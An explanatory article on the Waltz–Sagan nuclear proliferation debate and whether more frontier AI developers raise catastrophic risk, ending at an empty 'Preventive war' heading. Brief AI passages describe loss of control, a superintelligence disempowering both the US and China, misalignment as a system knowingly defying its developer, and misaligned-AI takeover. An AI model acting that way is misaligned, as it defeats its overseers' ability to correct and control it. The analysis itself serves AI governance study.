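# Nuclear Proliferation Optimism and Pessimism as an Analogy for Many AI Developers

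## What was the Waltz–Sagan debate, and why compare AI developers with nuclear states?

The Waltz–Sagan debate is a long-running dispute in international relations about whether the spread of nuclear weapons to more states makes the world safer or more dangerous. Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013), an American political scientist who explained the behaviour of states mainly by the structure of the international system, argued that a slow spread could make war less likely. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University who studies how organisations manage dangerous technology, argued that such a spread would make nuclear war and nuclear accidents more likely. People who fear a catastrophe from the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems similarly disagree about whether many developers are more dangerous than a few. A few companies build these systems, and several more are close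 behind.

### The two theses

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), a paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Waltz argued that having more nuclear states may be better. He disputed what he described as the common opinion, that more must be worse because each new nuclear state adds to the chance that someone will fire a weapon. Sagan replied in 1994 with "The Perils of Proliferation", published in *International Security*. By then he had worked in the nuclear and chemical division of the organisation that serves the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and had published a book on nuclear weapons accidents, *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

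In 1995 Waltz and Sagan set out their arguments in a joint book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. According to Sagan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), the 2002 edition added material on India and Pakistan, terrorism and missile defence, and the 2012 edition added Iraq, Iran, North Korea and the proposal to abolish nuclear weapons. The subtitle changed from *A Debate* to *A Debate Renewed* and then to *An Enduring Debate*.

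Waltz argued that states with nuclear weapons become cautious with one another because the damage a war could do is so great and so easy to foresee. He expected this caution to spread as more states slowly acquired the weapons, so he thought gradual spread was better than either no spread or rapid spread.

In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan argues that the professional military organisations that manage nuclear weapons have biases, inflexible routines and narrow interests that can lead to deliberate or accidental war, even when war does not benefit the state. He argues that the spread of nuclear weapons makes their use more likely because many new nuclear states lack the strong civilian control that restrains these tendencies.

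Proliferation optimists hold that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more states can reduce the risk of war, while proliferation pessimists hold that each added nuclear state raises the risk of deliberate, accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. Waltz was an optimist only in a relative sense. He thought that rapid spread might be destabilising, and he did not want the United States to give other states nuclear weapons for the sake of peace.

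The arms control analyst Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), called the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. This is too hard on Waltz, whose claim was comparative. He allowed in 1981 that a lesser state might one day fire some of its weapons, but thought this would add little danger for the rest of the world. One such use would be terrible, but it would not settle whether a world with fewer nuclear states would have seen more war. Krepon's point is stronger where a single failure could be final, as some people fear with advanced AI.

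### Deterrence, and the ways a weapon comes to be used

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a punishment that would outweigh any gain from it. Waltz distinguished it from defence, which dissuades an attacker by making the attack likely to fail, as a fortress does. A deterrent force offers no protection and dissuades because the attacker would suffer terribly afterwards. The strength of the threat depends on how likely the weapons are to survive a surprise attack. Nuclear weapons that can survive one and then strike back are called a second-strike force.

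Sagan identifies three conditions that the optimists' theory requires for stable deterrence between two states. The states must not launch preventive strikes, which are attacks meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. They must both build forces that could survive a first strike, and their arsenals must not be prone to accidental or unauthorised use.

The use of a nuclear weapon is deliberate when a government orders it. It is accidental when nobody decided on it, as when a fire sets off a warhead or a faulty circuit launches a missile. It is unauthorised when someone without the right to decide, such as a local commander or a thief, does so anyway. The distinction matters because fear of retaliation can restrain a government, and perhaps a commander, but has no effect on a faulty circuit. A false alarm can also lead to deliberate use, because a leader who wrongly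 believes that an attack has begun may order a strike. The political scientist Stephen Cimbala (2017) includes this danger in his description of the two camps. He writes that one side finds the spread of nuclear weapons more or less compatible with stability, while the other fears that it raises the risk of inadvertent war as well as deliberate attack.

### The nuclear states in 2026

Waltz counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and expected "ten or twelve or eighteen" someday. There are now nine. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists them as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Nuclear weapons have therefore spread as slowly as Waltz's thesis requires. SIPRI estimates that these states held 12,187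 warheads in January 2026, with between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert. Russia and the United States own about 83 per cent of the usable warheads.

The agreements around these arsenals have weakened. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May the conference that reviews the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus on a final document, for the third time running. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War arms control can work among three nuclear "peers", the third being China. China is still far behind in numbers, with around 620 warheads according to SIPRI; even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile. A third great nuclear power still matters to the debate, because Waltz's 1981 case depended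 partly on there being only two.

### Who counts as a frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the strongest publicly available models. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts five frontier developers based on their resources: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs within Google and Meta. It says these five together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a good deal of the computing power that further developers would need lies outside them.

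How many more there are depends on what "close to" means. Some companies publish the trained parameters of their models, known as weights, so that anyone can download and run them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best of these open-weight models at cyber tasks in October 2026, and it matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On that measure, widening the cutoff from three months behind the leaders to a year would add Z.ai, along with any other company in that range.

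A second definition uses a fixed threshold. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, takes frontier AI to mean models with capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. The two definitions can give very different counts of developers. If the leaders pull ahead, the number of developers near the top falls, while the number that have passed a given level of danger keeps rising as the laggards reach it. The count of nuclear states also uses a fixed threshold, so it includes Pakistan even though American warheads are better.

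### Loss of control and critical attempts

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes an extreme case in which the United States builds a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and fails to control it. The system could disempower both the United States and China, leaving China no better off than if it had lost to a superintelligence under American control.

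A critical attempt is the training or use of an AI system capable enough that a failure could not be undone. The idea assumes that at some level of capability, developers can no longer learn from their mistakes. Not everyone accepts this. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the premises behind different opinions on AI risk, lists one held by the computer scientist Yann LeCun: superintelligence will not be a single event in which one machine suddenly takes over. If he is right, developers may be able to correct advanced systems step by step, as engineers have done with other machines. If he is wrong, each developer that gets far enough makes its own critical attempt, and the number of developers looks much more important.

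### The comparison, link by link

The analogy usually compares AI developers to states, models to arsenals, and an AI catastrophe to nuclear use. The table adds some other comparisons that the argument needs.

| Nuclear weapons | AI | Doubt at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear-armed state | A frontier AI developer | Large: a company has no cities for a rival to threaten, and it lives under a government's laws |
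| An arsenal | The developer's models | Large: states keep warheads in reserve, while companies sell the daily use of their models |
| A new state acquires the bomb | A new company reaches the frontier | Moderate: no test explosion marks the moment |
| Nuclear use | An AI catastrophe | Large: with loss of control, no person need have chosen anything |
| A second-strike force | No obvious counterpart | The link is missing |
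| Military organisations | The companies' managers and staff | Small: both are large organisations with routines and internal rivalries |

The last link is sounder than it may look, because Sagan draws on organisation theory, which is largely about ordinary institutions, including companies. His chapter quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow on conflict between sales and production departments in firms. Waltz's argument is harder to apply to companies because it depends on retaliation.

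The kinds of nuclear use also have rough equivalents in AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with an AI system, from accidents, which are unintended failures that cause harm, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Misuse resembles deliberate use, except that the person responsible may be a customer or an outsider rather than the developer. Misalignment is closest to unauthorised use, but it is the AI system that disobeys rather than an officer.

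Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn raise a more basic objection to the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They point out that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude weapon changes its position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI is a matter of degree. This is a reason not to treat each new AI developer like a new nuclear state, though it would be a weaker reason if some level of capability turned out to make failures irreversible.

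Other nuclear analogies are possible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) keeps states as the actors and describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares a takeover by misaligned AI to a nuclear reactor meltdown. On that view, a developer is more like the operator of a power station than a nuclear state, and the natural questions are about regulation and who pays for the damage.

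### What researchers have drawn from the nuclear comparison

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, has systematically reviewed this literature. Hatz searched scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that paired nuclear terms such as "arms control" with artificial intelligence, then looked for more in their reference lists. Hatz considered only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Excluding those that engaged too little with any nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations, left 43 works.

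They fall into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, where authors study the physicists' attempts at secrecy and the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The second is international security and strategy, including MAIM. The third is international institutions and agreements, where there is much argument over whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, which draws on reactor licensing, liability law and incident reporting.

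Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing exactly how the situations differ. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI can also serve as a warning. And ambitious proposals become easier to discuss because statesmen once took equally ambitious ones seriously. The finding concerns how authors use the comparison and does not assess whether their advice is good. Hatz also repeats a caution from two of the reviewed works that nuclear history is a single case and doesn't show what would have happened otherwise.

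The survey has little that directly addresses the question that divided Waltz and Sagan, and neither man appears in its text or reference list. Parts of their dispute are scattered through it. Under security, Hatz reports a suggestion by Baum and colleagues, close to Waltz's view, that threats of retaliation could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully, but also a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to the question of how many developers there should be, with a scheme for limited proliferation of advanced AI. Sagan's subject, the reliability of the organisations in charge, falls mostly under domestic regulation, and none of the survey's four areas focuses on how the number of developers affects total risk. More recently, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham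 and colleagues (2026) use the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters to make an argument much like Sagan's about AI companies. They examine how any one developer drifts towards failure, not how many developers there should be.

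## Why did Waltz think more nuclear states may be better, and has the record supported him?

Waltz based his argument on the situation states face, and much less on the character of their rulers. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each must look after its own survival. A state will use force when it expects to gain more than it loses. Wars should therefore become rarer if weapons make conquest harder, surprise attacks less tempting and threats less useful for extracting concessions. He thought nuclear weapons had all these effects.

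Waltz's main reason is that nuclear weapons make it easier for governments to foresee how much they could lose in a war. Leaders who start a conventional war don't know whether they will win, and they are often too optimistic. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped for victory even though they believed their forces were about equal. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, counting on a series of events that was possible but not very likely. Such gambles appeal to leaders because defeat, if it comes, is distant and limited. In a war between nuclear states, leaders would doubt whether their country would survive, and they don't need a close estimate of the opposing forces to see that danger. An attacker could lose roughly one city for each warhead the other side can deliver, and whether that means two cities or ten hardly affects the decision to attack.

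So leaders only have to be sensitive to the harm they might suffer, not rational in any demanding sense. Waltz's examples were rulers whom Westerners thought mad. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once it seemed British troops might come. When Egypt and Libya raided each other in 1977, Libya's Muammar Qaddafi accepted mediation, even after two large Egyptian air strikes on a Libyan base.

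An old objection to nuclear deterrence is that an attacker might bet that its victim wouldn't retaliate, since destroying the attacker's cities would gain nothing and invite more warheads. Waltz answered that no government could safely make that bet. A conventional attack makes sense if success is probable, but a nuclear one makes sense only if success is certain, so the mere possibility of retaliation is enough to deter it. The defender also usually cares more about keeping its land than the attacker does about taking it.

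Deterrence protects only what plainly belongs to a state, which limits Waltz's argument. He wrote, "Where territorial claims are shadowy and disputed, deterrent writs do not run." He was thinking of the land Israel had occupied, but the same limit applies to Kashmir.

Waltz also expected nuclear weapons to slow arms races. Britain's launch of the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 made older battleships obsolete because they would have had to fight it. Missiles do not fight one another, so an old missile that can survive an attack is still a threat, and a state can stop building when it has enough. In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (Waltz, 1990), he called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace" that offered security at a reasonable cost. The savings on conventional forces are less certain than he thought. Schram, in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional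 war that can turn nuclear by accident. In the model, conventional strength affects both who is winning and how long the war lasts, and a longer war leaves more time for an accident. Schram finds that states may need larger conventional forces for deterrence once they take this risk into account.

### How small a deterrent can be

Waltz set three requirements for a deterrent force. At least some of its weapons had to appear able to survive an attack, their survival could not depend on firing early in response to what might be a false alarm, and the weapons could not be prone to accidental or unauthorised use. Sagan shared the first and third requirements, but he required weapons that could actually survive an attack.

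Waltz thought poor states could protect their nuclear weapons cheaply because the weapons are small, light and easy to hide. He remarked that people who fear terrorists could hide a bomb should not doubt that a government could. A lesser state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals think it had more. To strike first with confidence, an attacker would have to know how many warheads there were, where each one was, and that none would move. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee that it could destroy them all.

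Waltz used China to test whether a weak state can deter a strong one. In 1979 an analyst estimated that China had between 120 and 160 medium- and intermediate-range missiles of doubtful reliability, and 80 obsolete bombers, and believed that the Soviet Union had located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that "virtually all" was not good enough, since the few left might reach Moscow. He thought American planners had set the standard for deterrence absurdly high. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had at various times wanted to be able to destroy up to a quarter of the Soviet population and two-thirds of Soviet industry.

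Some statistical evidence supports the idea that an arsenal's survivability matters more than its size. In *Survivability not superiority*, Higgins re-examined Matthew Kroenig's finding that states with larger arsenals tend to win nuclear crises. When Higgins calculated the uncertainty correctly, without changing any of Kroenig's coding, the advantage of a larger arsenal was no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A survivable arsenal had the most consistent link with winning. Higgins calls this tentative because nuclear crises are so rare.

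Scattering and hiding nuclear weapons helps them survive an attack, but it also makes them harder to supervise, which can make accidents and unauthorised use more likely. Waltz recognised this problem but thought it applied to large arsenals. He argued that every nuclear state had gone through a period when its forces were crude, and that every one had kept control of them. He also thought new nuclear states would have every incentive to be careful. This is the weakest part of his case, because an organisation can have an incentive to be careful without being able to, and Sagan focused much of his reply on this point.

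### Five worries about new nuclear states

Waltz considered five ways in which new nuclear states might differ from old ones. One was that they might come in hostile pairs that share a border. He answered that the Soviet Union and China were such a pair, and that nuclear weapons had made them deal cautiously with each other. He added that nations bitter toward each other are seldom willing to run high risks.

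New nuclear states might also have fragile governments. Waltz thought very unstable governments were unlikely to build the bomb at all, because building it takes years of steady administration and the weapon is no use against a coup. If a nuclear state fell into turmoil later, he could not see whom a faction would use the weapons against. He answered the fear that revolutionary states would use them to spread revolution by arguing that few states keep a radical foreign policy for long. He also argued that a nuclear Libya would have to be careful even about what it said, because the victim of an anonymous attack might blame Libya and strike it.

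Another worry was that rivalries in regions with several nuclear states would be more complicated than a contest between two. Waltz thought more potential retaliators could strengthen deterrence, as a Soviet move in Europe already risked a British or French response as well as an American one. The last worry was that soldiers might control the weapons. He doubted that civilian control was secure in the Soviet Union, and in China the party and the army had fused, yet neither country had used its nuclear weapons. He also thought generals could be more cautious than politicians, because they dislike fighting under unfamiliar conditions.

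Waltz's replies are strongest where they expose a double standard. Many people feared that new nuclear states would do what the existing ones, some just as hostile and secretive, had not done. But several of the replies rely on the same two cases, the Soviet Union and China, over a few decades. Waltz also expected that if deterrence did fail, a few warheads would sober the leaders on both sides and quickly end the fighting, but nobody has tested this. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest's critical review of the later editions, describes the result as a world of safety nets beneath safety nets. It also notes that Iraq had replaced Libya as the state that nuclear weapons would make more careful.

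### Slow spread, and only two great powers

One of two conditions that readers often overlook in Waltz's 1981 paper is that nuclear weapons spread slowly. Waltz thought states needed time to learn what the weapons can and cannot do for them. He said he would be surprised if the number of nuclear states doubled in the next decade.

The other condition is bipolarity, the division of the world between two dominant states. In explaining the long peace after 1945, Waltz gave it as much space as nuclear weapons. When there are several great powers, each must guess who will side with whom, threats are harder to trace, and nobody is clearly responsible for meeting them. When there are only two, each knows where the danger lies and relies mainly on its own strength, which is easier to judge than a coalition's. He thought wars usually came from misjudgements of this kind.

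Waltz did not expect nuclear weapons to create new great powers, because that status required economic, political and military resources together. Nor could states combine small arsenals into a large one, since no state will let another make a decision that could destroy it. He was optimistic about adding small deterrents to a world dominated by two superpowers, and he gave no reason to welcome many rivals of equal strength. Anyone applying his argument to AI companies competing closely at the frontier has to account for this difference.

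Nuclear weapons have continued to spread slowly, but the dominance of two great powers is weakening. Of the states that have joined Waltz's original seven, only Pakistan and North Korea still have nuclear weapons, and most of the smaller arsenals have stayed modest, as he predicted. The exception is China, which Waltz listed with Britain and France among the states that showed no inclination to join an arms race. Some analysts now treat China as a third nuclear peer. If it becomes one, the United States will have to plan against two rivals that might act together, the kind of calculation Waltz thought dangerous.

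### What the formal models add

A year after Waltz's paper, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) modeled part of his argument in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*. They assumed that a conflict may become nuclear if only one side has nuclear weapons, but that fear of retaliation prevents this if both do. In their model, as more states acquire nuclear weapons, the chance that a conflict between two states becomes nuclear first rises, then falls, and reaches zero when every state has them.

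As nuclear weapons spread, the number of dangerous pairs of states, in which one is armed and the other is not, first rises and then falls. This count treats every pair of states as equally likely to quarrel. If *n* states out of *N* have nuclear weapons, there are *n* × (*N* − *n*) dangerous pairs. Among ten states there are 9 such pairs when one state is armed, 25 when five are armed and none when all ten are. Nine of the 193 members of the United Nations have nuclear weapons, so there are 1,656 dangerous pairs. A tenth nuclear state would raise the number to 1,830, and it would keep rising until about half the members were armed.

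On this count, a gradual, general spread makes things worse for a very long time. *Selective* spread does better in the model, because most pairs of states have nothing to fight about. If one of two bitter rivals has the bomb, giving it to the other removes the pair that matters most. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker concluded that proliferation may be less dangerous than a nuclear imbalance. But a new nuclear state affects its other neighbours too. Pakistan's bomb balanced India's, but it also left Afghanistan and Iran next to a nuclear state. The fall to zero also depends on counting only deliberate use, since two nuclear states can still have an accident.

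The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito (1981), in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, accepted that additional nuclear deterrents might make deliberate nuclear war less likely while making accidental war more likely. They later became more doubtful about what models of proliferation could show. Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, point out that one has to know how much more cautious each state becomes as others arm, because there are also more states that might start a war.

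In a hypothetical example, if each of nine nuclear states independently had a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 8.6 per cent. If a tenth state armed, the total would stay the same only if the chance for each of the ten were about 0.9 per cent. With a smaller improvement, the world would be more dangerous even though the original nine had all become more careful. Brito and Intriligator thought most models in economics and political science could not predict changes of this size. They also judged that most of the risk probably came from accidents and other inadvertent acts, which are more central to Sagan's argument than to Waltz's.

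### What the statistics show

Asal and Beardsley (2007), in *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, used data from the International Crisis Behavior project to compare the violence in past crises with the number of nuclear states involved. Crises involving a nuclear state were more likely to end without violence, and war was less likely with each additional nuclear state. The pattern held when they accounted for conventional strength and other factors. They warned that it did not show that adding nuclear states to a crisis could prevent war, and that it did not address other risks of proliferation.

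A study that starts from crises cannot show whether nuclear weapons cause more of them. The same two researchers, Beardsley and Asal, took up that question in *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009), using all international crises from 1945 to 2000. Opponents of nuclear states again held back from violence. Having the weapons made little difference to how often a state was in a crisis, but states with nuclear weapons programmes had more crises. This suggests that seeking the bomb may be more dangerous than having it, which a comparison of armed and unarmed states can easily miss.

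Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, took a wider sample, comparing pairs of states year by year. The odds of war fell steeply when both states had nuclear weapons, but disputes and wars were both more likely when only one did. Rauchhaus also found that nuclear states took more risks in minor disputes with each other, and concluded that optimists and pessimists were each partly right.

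Later analysis did not support the steep fall. Bell and Miller (2013), in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing accepted results*, reported that a computational error had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. The original figures implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. The full reanalysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and others in either wars or minor clashes. Pairs with one nuclear state had more minor clashes but no more wars. Bell and Miller attributed this to states widening their interests after they acquire the bomb. They found less evidence that weak states use it to protect themselves while attacking stronger ones.

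Careful researchers can reach such different answers because they have so few cases to study. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) uses data on 167 countries from 1954 to 2010. It scores the conflict between each pair of countries from 0 to 6 every year, based on the level of hostility and the number of battle deaths.

| Pairs of states | Number of pairs | Years of data, all pairs together | Average conflict score |
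|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One has them | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both have them | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| India and Pakistan only, both armed | 1 | 21 | 3.54 |

The link between nuclear weapons and conflict in this table more likely arises because states with enemies want the bomb than because the bomb causes conflict. Most unarmed pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have no quarrel. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict. Five pairs account for over four-fifths of the total score, and India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter.

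With so few cases, one war can decide a result. If a group has no wars, an ordinary logistic regression (the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes) has no finite estimate of how much safer that group is, and the software may report a huge number that means very little. With one war added, the estimate becomes an ordinary size. The 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan had close to 1,000 battle deaths, the usual threshold for a war, so results can depend heavily on whether a researcher counts it.

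Even a record of no wars over 1,115 pair-years would not rule out a substantial risk. If the true rate were one war in every 370 pair-years, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no wars over that period. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, so at that rate they would fight about one war a decade. This calculation treats all pairs as equally likely to fight, which they are not.

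The results also depend on researchers' methods and the outcomes they measure. Researchers who handle differences between pairs of states in another way can recover a deterrent effect and weaken the evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, attribute the mixed results to earlier researchers' neglect of indirect conflict, in which states fight without confronting each other openly. They find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in it. If they are right, deterrence moves some of the fighting between two nuclear states elsewhere, where it harms other people.

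Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, found in their data that other nations are more likely to recognise nuclear-armed states. Fox and colleagues reproduced the result exactly in 2020 from the original data and code. The finding fits the idea that nuclear weapons bring standing, which Waltz had listed among the motives for acquiring them, but it provides little evidence about war.

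Together, the tests moderately support Waltz's claim that states act with more restraint once a crisis involves nuclear weapons. They do not establish that more nuclear states mean fewer wars. They also cannot measure the danger that most concerns his critics, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan come closest to the case that Waltz and his critics had in mind. They are hostile neighbours with a disputed border and small arsenals, and Pakistan's army often governs the country. Much of the argument about them concerns the stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a small conventional war.

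Snyder's version depends on nuclear war being very unlikely. A different mechanism, which Robert Powell set out in a formal model in 2015, may fit Pakistan better. India has much stronger conventional forces, but using all of them would raise the risk of nuclear war, so it holds some back. Pakistan, which cares more about Kashmir, can then start a limited fight that India would otherwise have crushed. On this account, Pakistan gains because escalation is a real danger. Robert Jervis doubted Snyder's version because the side that starts a small war can never be sure of keeping it small.

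Bailo and Goldsmith tested the paradox on three pairs of nuclear states. To estimate what would have happened without the second arsenal, they compared each pair with a weighted mix of other pairs whose conflicts had followed a similar course until both states in the nuclear pair were armed. After 1990, the year from which they count Pakistan as a nuclear state, conflict between India and Pakistan jumped while conflict in the comparison group hardly changed. China and India showed no such jump after 1988. Conflict between North Korea and the United States was lower than in its comparison group after 2006, though there were only four years of data. The paradox therefore fits only one of the three cases, India and Pakistan, which is the case that made the theory popular.

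Even that case is open to doubt. Egypt and Israel make up more than half of the Indian and Pakistani twin, and they had made peace in 1979, so the twin may understate how much conflict to expect in South Asia in the 1990s. The insurgency in Kashmir also began before 1990. And the scoring counts every war with at least 1,000 deaths in a year as equally severe, then averages over five years, so the years around Kargil score higher than the years around the 1971 war, which killed many more people. A measure based on deaths would make the nuclear period look milder.

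The Kargil war came a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights on the Indian side. India drove them back in weeks of heavy fighting but kept its own forces from crossing the line. Optimists emphasise that the war stayed small. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, argues that nuclear deterrence is the most convincing reason it did not become a full-scale war. Sumit Ganguly agrees, and thinks that world opinion could not have held India back when its public was angry and an election was coming.

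For pessimists, the war should not have happened at all. S. Paul Kapur argues that the bomb emboldened Pakistan to start it, and he cites India's army chief at the time, who said that India stayed behind the line mainly to win international support. The evidence is inconclusive. Bailo and Goldsmith point out that Kapur infers Pakistan's boldness partly from a statement by Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, that the bomb would deter India, though deterring an attack is different from feeling free to make one. They are just as critical of Ganguly, who admits that he has no clear public statement from Indian leaders and infers their motives.

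The Kargil war fits Waltz's argument better than his critics suggest, because he had said that deterrence does not cover disputed land. But he also wrote that nuclear states would not want to fight at all, and the war is evidence against that. He wrote that the bomb would spare Pakistan a ruinous conventional arms race with India, but the large conventional forces that both countries still maintain are evidence against this claim too.

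India held back in two later crises. After gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001, it massed hundreds of thousands of troops on the border for months and then withdrew them. It did not strike Pakistan after the Mumbai attacks of 2008, in which gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people. An optimist would say that Pakistan's nuclear weapons prevented two invasions. A pessimist would answer that those weapons also protected the country the gunmen came from, and that two nuclear-armed militaries had faced each other for months with many opportunities for a mistake.

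India then began to retaliate. In 2016 its soldiers raided across the Line of Control after an attack on an army base. In February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, its aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, in Pakistan itself. Pakistan responded with air strikes, shot down an Indian aircraft and captured the pilot. It returned the pilot within days, and the crisis ended. Optimists see two governments looking for a way out, while pessimists note that the first Indian air strike on Pakistani soil since 1971 came after both countries had acquired the bomb.

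In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles, artillery and large numbers of drones. India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one near the army's headquarters at Rawalpindi. A ceasefire followed on 10 May.

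Optimists can say that neither army invaded, that the fighting lasted days rather than weeks, and that India and Pakistan have fought nothing on the scale of their 1971 war since both acquired nuclear weapons. This supports Waltz, because his claim was about large wars. Yet from 2016 to 2025 each Indian response went further than the last, and both sides learned from the crises that they could strike harder and still stop in time. Waltz expected states to grow more cautious the longer they had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan seem to have learned where the limits are by moving closer to them, and nobody knows how much further they can escalate safely.

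### The case for arming allies

Waltz's argument has practical relevance again for countries that rely on American protection. Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should pursue the most modern capabilities, including some related to nuclear weapons. Polls in South Korea have shown for years that most people want the country to have its own nuclear weapons.

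Waltz quoted the British politician Hugh Gaitskell, who attributed the wish for a British bomb to doubts that Americans would risk their own cities for Europe. A state that would quickly lose a conventional war can threaten to defend its own territory with nuclear weapons more credibly than a distant ally can. By that logic, a Polish or South Korean bomb would be the kind of small, defensive deterrent Waltz had in mind. It would also balance a nuclear neighbour, as Bueno de Mesquita and Riker recommended. Waltz did not expect one new nuclear state to lead many others to follow. The United States had tolerated Israel's weapons and continued nuclear trade with India after its 1974 test, and few other states had gone nuclear.

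The best replies concern the period when allies are still arming. An ally would need years to build a survivable force, and until then it would have a nuclear weapons programme but no deterrent, a position that Beardsley and Asal associate with more crises. Its rivals would have a reason to strike before it finished. Waltz's argument also assumes that nuclear weapons spread slowly, so it would not apply if doubts about American guarantees drove several allies to arm at once.

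Waltz thought the most persuasive alternative to nuclear weapons was an American security guarantee with troops stationed in the country. His example of a country that had found security without the bomb was South Korea, where many officials believed in 1981 that they would lose more in American support than they would gain from a weapon. Their successors face the same choice, and their answer depends largely on how much they still trust the guarantee.

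## Why did Sagan think more nuclear states would be worse?

Sagan accepts that a nuclear war could ruin the state that started it, and that leaders can see this. But he replies to Waltz that military organisations, not statesmen, store, move and launch nuclear weapons, and that these organisations can endanger the state even when everyone in them is sane and competent.

### Two ideas from organisation theory

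One of Sagan's starting points is bounded rationality, an idea that Herbert Simon and James March developed. People in large organisations mean to act sensibly, but they cannot gather and weigh all the relevant information, so they simplify. They follow standard procedures, settle for the first option that is good enough, and look for trouble where their training taught them to. In 1962, for example, the Soviet government badly wanted to keep its missiles in Cuba secret. But its construction crews followed their usual routine and laid out the air-defence sites in the same Star of David pattern they used at home, and American analysts recognised it.

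Sagan also draws on the idea that the parts of an organisation have different goals. Commands compete for budgets, headquarters and field units disagree, and officers consider their own careers. A military branch that skilfully protects its size and independence may harm the country by doing so.

A state that wants to be safe can therefore fail to act safely at several points. Leaders learn about the world largely from what their organisations report. They choose among plans the military has already written, and people far from the capital then carry out the chosen plan by following routines.

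Sagan uses some of Waltz's own work to argue against him. Waltz thought the superpowers had built far more weapons than deterrence required, and blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking" in both countries. Sagan asks why fuzzy thinking could not also produce forces too weak to survive an attack. Waltz had also written, in his general theory of international politics, that states need not be rational, because those that do badly will "fall by the wayside". Sagan points out that a nuclear state may do so by using its weapons, which would be a disaster for others too.

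Much of Sagan's evidence comes from the United States. He considers the country a hard test for his theory because its military is professional and under firm civilian control, so any problems there should be worse elsewhere. That is reasonable as far as control goes, but the United States also had one of the two largest arsenals, with many weapons ready for use at short notice. This gave it more chances to fail than a state with twenty warheads in storage would have.

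### Preventive war

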